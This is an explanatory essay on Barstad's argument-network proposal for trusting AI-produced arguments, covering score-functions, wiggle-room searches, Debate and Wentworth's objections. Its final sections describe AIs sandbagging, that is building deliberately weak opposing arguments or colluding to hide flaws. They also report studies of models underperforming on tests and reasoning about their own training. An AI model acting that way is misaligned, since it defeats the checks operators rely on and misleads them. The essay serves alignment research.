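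He doesn't give a formula for the points, but several from statistics would work. One awards the natural logarithm of the probability that the AI gave to what happened. Suppose an AI estimates a 90 per cent chance that a reviewer will agree. If it reports 90 per cent, its expected score is about −0.33. If it exaggerates and reports 99 per cent, that falls to about −0.47, so it does better by reporting its real estimate.

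In one version, the AIs bet on individual answers. In another, they write functions that make predictions for a whole range of experiments, and each looks for cases where the other's function will fail. In the most elaborate version, they make general statements from which a computer can derive predictions. Barstad illustrates this with a simulated ball. An AI has to predict where the ball will end up and also state how its position in each frame of a video depends on the frames before. This gives an opponent many more chances to catch a false statement, much as a lawyer can question a witness about details until the story stops making sense. An AI that contradicts itself loses a lot of points.

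The bets directly reward accuracy only in experiments that people actually run. For the rest, Barstad relies on short code and similar checks, which have the same weaknesses here as they do for STVs. Two AIs competing for points could also share a reason to mislead people that matters more to them than winning.

### Debate and factored cognition

Barstad's method resembles Debate, a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in which two AIs argue before a human judge. A debate has to be fairly short and follows only one path through the possible arguments, whereas an argument-network sets out the whole argument without requiring any reviewer to keep all of it in mind. The Debate proposal also suggests training a model to predict the judge's decisions and stand in for the judge most of the time.

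Barstad thinks Debate may be simpler, need less computing power and work better for AIs around human level. He hopes argument-networks could handle more complex arguments and give people stronger assurance that an AI isn't tricking them, partly because the operators can check whether an AI could get a high score for opposite conclusions. He says he isn't confident he understands Debate properly.

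Factored cognition means splitting a problem among people who each see only one part. In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that this approach works badly in human organisations, and that AI proposals whose individual parts imitate people would have the same difficulties. He cited an experiment by the research organisation Ought, in which programmers each worked on a problem for a few minutes before passing it on, with poor results.

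Barstad said that the result didn't surprise him, but that much better results wouldn't have surprised him either. He imagines people spending 30 to 60 minutes or more on a node, and the score-function can be based on people who are hard to fool rather than on the average reviewer. It also wouldn't matter much if the process were very inefficient. Reviewing every node about a piece of code could take far longer than writing the code, but real people would review few of the nodes or none. The AI needs to find only one good way to make its case, so the method could work even if most arguments don't split up well.

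The strongest part of this reply is that Barstad's reviewers would only check a solution that an AI had already found and divided up for them, whereas the programmers had to solve the problem in pieces. Still, this works only if the argument can be broken into steps that people can understand. Barstad's imaginary friend makes this point with a child who keeps asking "why?" at bedtime. The answers soon involve the Earth's rotation, and a full explanation would branch in more directions than anyone could follow. Barstad agrees that some arguments may be beyond people however finely an AI divides them. His gut feeling is "cautious optimism", and he would explore the method alongside others without relying on it.

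### Flaws that nobody can find

A long argument can be wrong even though nobody can find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem for Debate in 2020 and called it obfuscated arguments. A dishonest AI presents an argument with many steps, and an honest opponent can tell that the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step.

For instance, suppose someone multiplies two different, very large primes, and an AI claims that the result is prime. The AI divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of the result into a million ranges, and for each range it adds a node stating that the range contains no factor of the result. Exactly one of these nodes is false, and finding it could take an enormous amount of computation. A reviewer who looks at a random node would be right to give it a 99.9999 per cent chance of being true. If the score-function treats the nodes as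 independent, it will give the whole argument about a 37 per cent chance of being sound, when the real chance is zero.

This problem is avoidable here because a quick mathematical test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Another AI could use that test to build a much shorter network for the opposite conclusion. Many questions about AI designs may have no comparable test.

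In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of Debate that partly solves the problem. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks a smaller claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the process repeats with that claim. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest AI can win without needing much more computation than its opponent.

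One of those assumptions is that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. The argument about the million ranges isn't stable, because lowering the probability for each node from 99.9999 to 99.9998 per cent would reduce the score from about 37 to 14 per cent. Barstad's score-function could use a similar check to reject networks this sensitive. But it would also reject true conclusions if the AI couldn't find a stable argument for them, and nobody knows whether there is a stable argument that a given AGI is aligned.

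## Searching for contradictions to test the scoring

Barstad's score-function is useful only if a high score means that an argument deserves trust. For the questions that matter most, the operators can't check this against a known answer. But a claim and its opposite can't both be true, so Barstad suggests having AIs argue for both. If both arguments get high scores, the operators know that at least one of them supports a false conclusion, even if they can't tell which.

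### What counts as wiggle-room

Suppose a score-function S gives every argument-network a number, and the operators trust any network that scores at least t. S has "wiggle-room" if, for some claim p, one network arguing for p and another arguing for not-p both score at least t.

Barstad introduces the idea with a much simpler test, in which an AI argues that 97 isn't prime by supplying a list of whole numbers whose product is 97. As he words the test, the list 1 and 97 would pass even though 97 is prime. If the operators instead ask for two whole numbers greater than 1, an AI can show that 91 isn't prime by answering 7 and 13, but no answer will pass the test for 97.

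A score-function for arguments can have such holes in far more places, and the operators would rely on AIs to find them. An AI that cares only about its score has no reason to favour the true side, so it will use any trick that raises the score of its network for p, and then do the same for not-p. Barstad calls this "failing visibly", because the AI earns points by showing that it can deceive people.

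The operators could also measure progress by checking whether added restrictions force the AIs to use more steps to reach a contradiction. In *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, Barstad starts with predictions of whether mathematicians would accept each step of a proof. He acknowledges that the first search may show that an AI could convince them of almost anything. The operators would then add restrictions, such as accepting only steps that reviewers would be very confident about, and search again.

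Some contradictions appear only when someone puts several arguments together. One network might conclude that a program always stops, and another that it prints a new number every second forever. Barstad would have an AI extend a rival's network, merging any identical nodes, until it contains high-scoring nodes with contradictory conclusions. Another AI could then try to do the same to the combined network.

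Even a contradiction about something trivial would matter, because an AI that can get high scores for both p and not-p can join the two argument networks and add two steps that any reviewer would accept. The first step is that p implies that either p is true or the AGI is aligned. The second is that this, together with not-p, implies that the AGI is aligned. Unless the score-function penalises the combined network for its length or detects the conflict, an AI that can get high scores for contradictory claims about chess could get a high score for any conclusion.

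The easiest way to remove wiggle-room is to approve nothing. Barstad therefore also wants a score-function to have "reach", meaning a wide range of claims for which an AI can get a high score on at least one side. These invented scores show how the two aims conflict:

| Claim | Best score for | Best score against |
|---|---|---|
| There is always a larger prime | 98 | 20 |
| This program never crashes | 91 | 45 |
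| This AGI is aligned | 84 | 82 |

With a threshold of 80, AIs can argue successfully both that the AGI is aligned and that it isn't. Raising the threshold to 90 removes the contradiction, but then the score-function can't settle the question. Barstad thinks low wiggle-room might be achievable in mathematics and computer science but hard elsewhere, which would leave out much of what people need to know about an AGI.

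### Having AIs write the score-function

One commenter's first impression was that the score-function was doing "a whole lot of work", and Barstad agreed. The operators could try to write the function themselves, using their own standards for good arguments. If every version had wiggle-room, Barstad would ask AIs for better ones. He compares this to having magicians set the rules for other magicians, since they know which tricks a rule such as "no cards" would prevent. Yudkowsky has written that people make regular, predictable errors. Barstad more or less agrees, but adds that people also get things right in predictable ways, and that a superintelligence would know when they do.

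The AIs that propose score-functions would earn points for low wiggle-room and wide reach. They could lose points if their functions approved conclusions that people can show to be false. The AIs that build the networks wouldn't lose points for false conclusions, because the operators want them to expose mistakes.

The imaginary friend sees an obvious way to cheat by writing a score-function that approves whatever its author likes. For example, a score-function could approve a network only if the network's conclusion is either "97 is prime" or "this AGI is aligned". No AI can get a high score for the opposite of either, so the function has no wiggle-room. But it would approve the claim about the AGI even if the claim were false, so its consistency doesn't prove that the AGI is aligned.

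Barstad proposes limiting what the AIs can write by requiring them to assemble their functions from building blocks that people had made. In the strictest version, people would write nearly all of the function and an AI would only choose the values of a few settings. The operators would also cap the length of the code, because a short program has little room for special exceptions. The code of the prediction programs wouldn't count towards the cap, so even a very short score-function could use detailed knowledge of people.

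The questions about a node that a score-function can use need limits too. Barstad's example involves P≠NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. An AI trying to convince people that the conjecture is false could include in its score-function the question of whether each node concludes that P≠NP, and subtract points if reviewers would answer yes. Barstad would prevent this by allowing only questions from an approved list of perhaps 40. If the AIs could add their own questions, programs would first predict whether reviewers would find each one at least as general and unsuspicious as those on the list.

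Finally, no part of the function should have access to what the network is about. The part that rates a node might receive only the node's template and the reviewers' predicted answers. The part that rates the whole network would receive the nodes' scores and the links between them. Other AIs could test this separation by trying to guess the network's conclusion from the same information.

The cap on length works best against widespread bias. A function of 1,000 bytes contains 8,000 bits, so it can't store separate verdicts on more than 8,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. But an AI needs very little space to mislead people about one question, so in that case the operators depend on hiding the subject. Even an AI that only chooses 20 settings, with 100 possible values for each, can pick from 10⁴⁰ functions, some of which might happen to favour the conclusion it wants.

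### Testing the restrictions

Barstad would repeat the search across score-functions to find out whether the restrictions leave room for bias. The AIs would look for two permitted score-functions that both have low wiggle-room and do well on the operators' criteria, then try to get a high score for p from one and for not-p from the other. If they succeed, low wiggle-room within a single function isn't enough to make its conclusions trustworthy.

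This test exposes the fixed list by comparing two functions that the rules permit. If the rules permit a function that approves "97 is prime" and "this AGI is aligned", they presumably also permit one that approves "97 is prime" and "this AGI is not aligned". Neither the first search nor a check against known answers would expose the problem, because each function is internally consistent and right about 97.

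The operators may not know which restrictions to place on score-functions, or how strict to make them. Barstad would let them define a range of sets of restrictions and search for disagreements among the score-functions that any of those sets permit. His draft gives an example with four levels of rules, in which people write only the top level. If score-functions under very different restrictions still supported the same conclusions, that would suggest more than one safeguard was working.

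No one could check this many functions one by one. To save computing power, Barstad would have AIs bet on what a search would find, much as they bet on people's answers in a Bayes-game. For instance, an AI could bet that it can get a certain score for a given claim, or that no rival can find a score-function with much less wiggle-room.

### Wentworth's objections

In March 2023, Wentworth published *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, an essay about people who hire experts in subjects they don't understand. It opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. Wentworth expects the same ignorance to be the main obstacle when people hand alignment research to an AI. They wouldn't know what to ask for and might not notice when they received something useless, so they couldn't improve by trial and error.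 *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* replies to this worry and a similar one from Yudkowsky, and summarises both as "garbage-in, garbage-out".

Barstad and Wentworth discussed the contradiction search in a comment thread that year. After what he called a quick skim, Wentworth said that the proposal didn't seem to address the problem at all. He saw nothing in it that would reveal when people can't judge the steps of an argument, or don't realise that they can't, and no way to check that the system was asking the right questions.

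Barstad replied that searching for wiggle-room was one of the main ways to reveal it. He also thought that Wentworth was speaking too generally, because whether people can judge an argument depends on which people and which arguments. A superintelligence might be able to fool smart people in some conditions and not in others. He then posted some much shorter summaries, and Wentworth said that they still had too many pieces. Wentworth made three specific objections:

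1. A score-function that never rewards contradictory conclusions can still reward false ones.
2. If people don't understand what they are doing, there is no reason to expect their restrictions to make a consistent score-function more trustworthy.
3. A superintelligence could describe when people are hard to fool, but people would need a way to get that description and to tell whether it was accurate.

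Barstad accepted the first objection, calling consistency "a necessary but not sufficient condition". To answer the others, he listed three possible causes of low wiggle-room. The score-function might reliably pick out good human judgements, which is what the operators want. It might contain enough intelligence to work out which conclusions to favour. Or whoever wrote it might have built in a bias towards particular conclusions. The restrictions are meant to rule out the second and third causes, leaving the first as the likely explanation. A short function can't contain that much intelligence, and one that can't detect the subject has trouble favouring a particular conclusion.

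He supported this with an analogy about two bowls. One never leaks, and the other is watertight except on Sunday afternoons. The second is often harder to make, because it needs everything that keeps water in the first bowl and also a mechanism for the leak. Similarly, a score-function that misleads people about one subject must still withstand a search for contradictions about everything else. It must also be right about known facts, the results of safe experiments and the output of programs that AIs write inside their networks. Its author then has to add an exception that allows one false conclusion and blocks the true one, which makes the code longer and therefore loses points.

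Barstad's argument also applies if the biased function scores as well as the honest one, because AIs could then submit both and show that they support opposite conclusions. A bias would escape the second-level test only if every function without it scored too low to count.

If his assumptions were right, Barstad expected score-functions that gave correct answers wherever people could check to agree with each other on questions people couldn't check. Most of the best functions would support the same conclusions. They would agree more as the restrictions became stricter, and the restrictions that people trusted most would increase agreement the most. If he was wrong, AIs would keep finding permitted functions that supported opposite conclusions, and he hoped that people wouldn't have relied on this strategy alone.

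Barstad ended by asking whether his idea was clearer. The thread contains no reply from Wentworth, so it isn't known whether the longer explanation changed his mind. A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay thought it gave too little weight to people's ability to understand ideas they couldn't have invented. The reviewer expected some benefit from outsourcing, but only if people moved slowly and had strong protection against superhuman deception, which nobody yet knew how to build.

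### Errors that every reviewer shares

Barstad's three causes aren't exhaustive. A score-function could be short and unintelligent, have no built-in preference, and still approve a false conclusion because every reviewer would make the same mistake. The mistake would come from programs that correctly predict people's answers. Those programs don't count towards the cap on code length, and the restrictions on the score-function don't affect them. This could be called a kind of bias, but the function's author didn't put it there.

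The search for contradictions would still catch many shared errors. In the early nineteenth century, many mathematicians believed that a continuous curve must have a definite slope at nearly every point. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a continuous curve that has no definite slope anywhere. If an AI had built argument-networks for mathematicians in 1800, it could have got a high score for the common belief by appealing to their intuition. But it might also have found a proof of the opposite whose steps they would accept. The contradiction would have shown that their intuition was flawed, even though no reviewer had doubted it.

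That works because the mathematicians' other beliefs led to the truth. Suppose instead that every reviewer believes an AGI that behaves well in all of a certain set of tests will also behave well after its release. If this is false, but nothing else they accept can be used to show that, AIs can get a high score only for the wrong conclusion. All the permitted score-functions will agree, and removing the less reliable reviewers won't help. Stricter rules might even increase the agreement that Barstad's convergence tests require. The bowl analogy covers a leak that someone adds on purpose, but here the flaw is a mistaken belief that all the reviewers share.

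The restrictions can also cause a one-sided error by themselves. A false claim may have a persuasive argument of ten steps, while the shortest good argument against it has 10,000. If the operators reject every network with more than 1,000 steps, they will never see the contradiction.

So Barstad has a good answer to part of Wentworth's second objection. People don't need to know in advance which restrictions are too loose, because the AIs can show them. But if the restrictions and the reviewers all fail in the same direction, there may be no contradiction to find. Such a shared failure is more likely when people don't understand the subject.

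### Would the AIs really look?

The method assumes that AIs try to get the highest possible score on every request. In the third post, the imaginary friend asks how Barstad would ensure this, and he answers, "That I leave as an exercise to the reader". He does mention that training might get stuck before it finds any system that makes an honest effort every time. In *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, he says such systems would be trivial to obtain if people had unlimited ability to train AIs by gradient descent, the standard method of improving a network through many small adjustments. He doesn't know how hard it would be in reality, with a deadline.

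An AI with other goals could easily defeat the search. To make people believe p, it could build the best network possible for p and a deliberately poor one for not-p. Competition makes this harder, because a rival could earn points by building a good network for not-p. Barstad needs only one of the competing AIs to make a full effort. But if they were all trained similarly, they might have the same reason to hold back.

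In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reported cases in which a model deliberately gave wrong answers on a test after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Apollo Research, October 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. According to Apollo, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. These models are far less capable than the AGI Barstad imagines, and they did not usually behave this way. Still, an AI that thinks about the later effects of its training may have a reason to give up points now, which Barstad assumes it won't do.

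If an AI produces two high-scoring networks with opposite conclusions, the score-function has failed, whatever the AI's motives. If the AIs find nothing, the operators have to consider how hard the AIs tried. Suppose that before the search the operators give a score-function a 50 per cent chance of having wiggle-room, and that AIs making a full effort would find it 95 per cent of the time. A failed search then reduces the chance to about 5 per cent. But if there is also a 30 per cent chance that all the AIs are hiding what they find, the same result reduces it only to about 25 per cent, and repeating the search with the same AIs could never bring it below 23 per cent.

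The operators could check whether the AIs are holding back by giving them score-functions with known holes. An AI that missed an easy hole would look suspicious, but a clever AI might report only the holes that people could have found. In a 2025 exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, one team trained some models to underperform, and another team couldn't reliably tell them apart from ordinary models. Further training on even a single correct example did restore the underperforming models' abilities. The operators could try this with contradictions they already know about, but they would have no correct example for a hole that only the AI has found.
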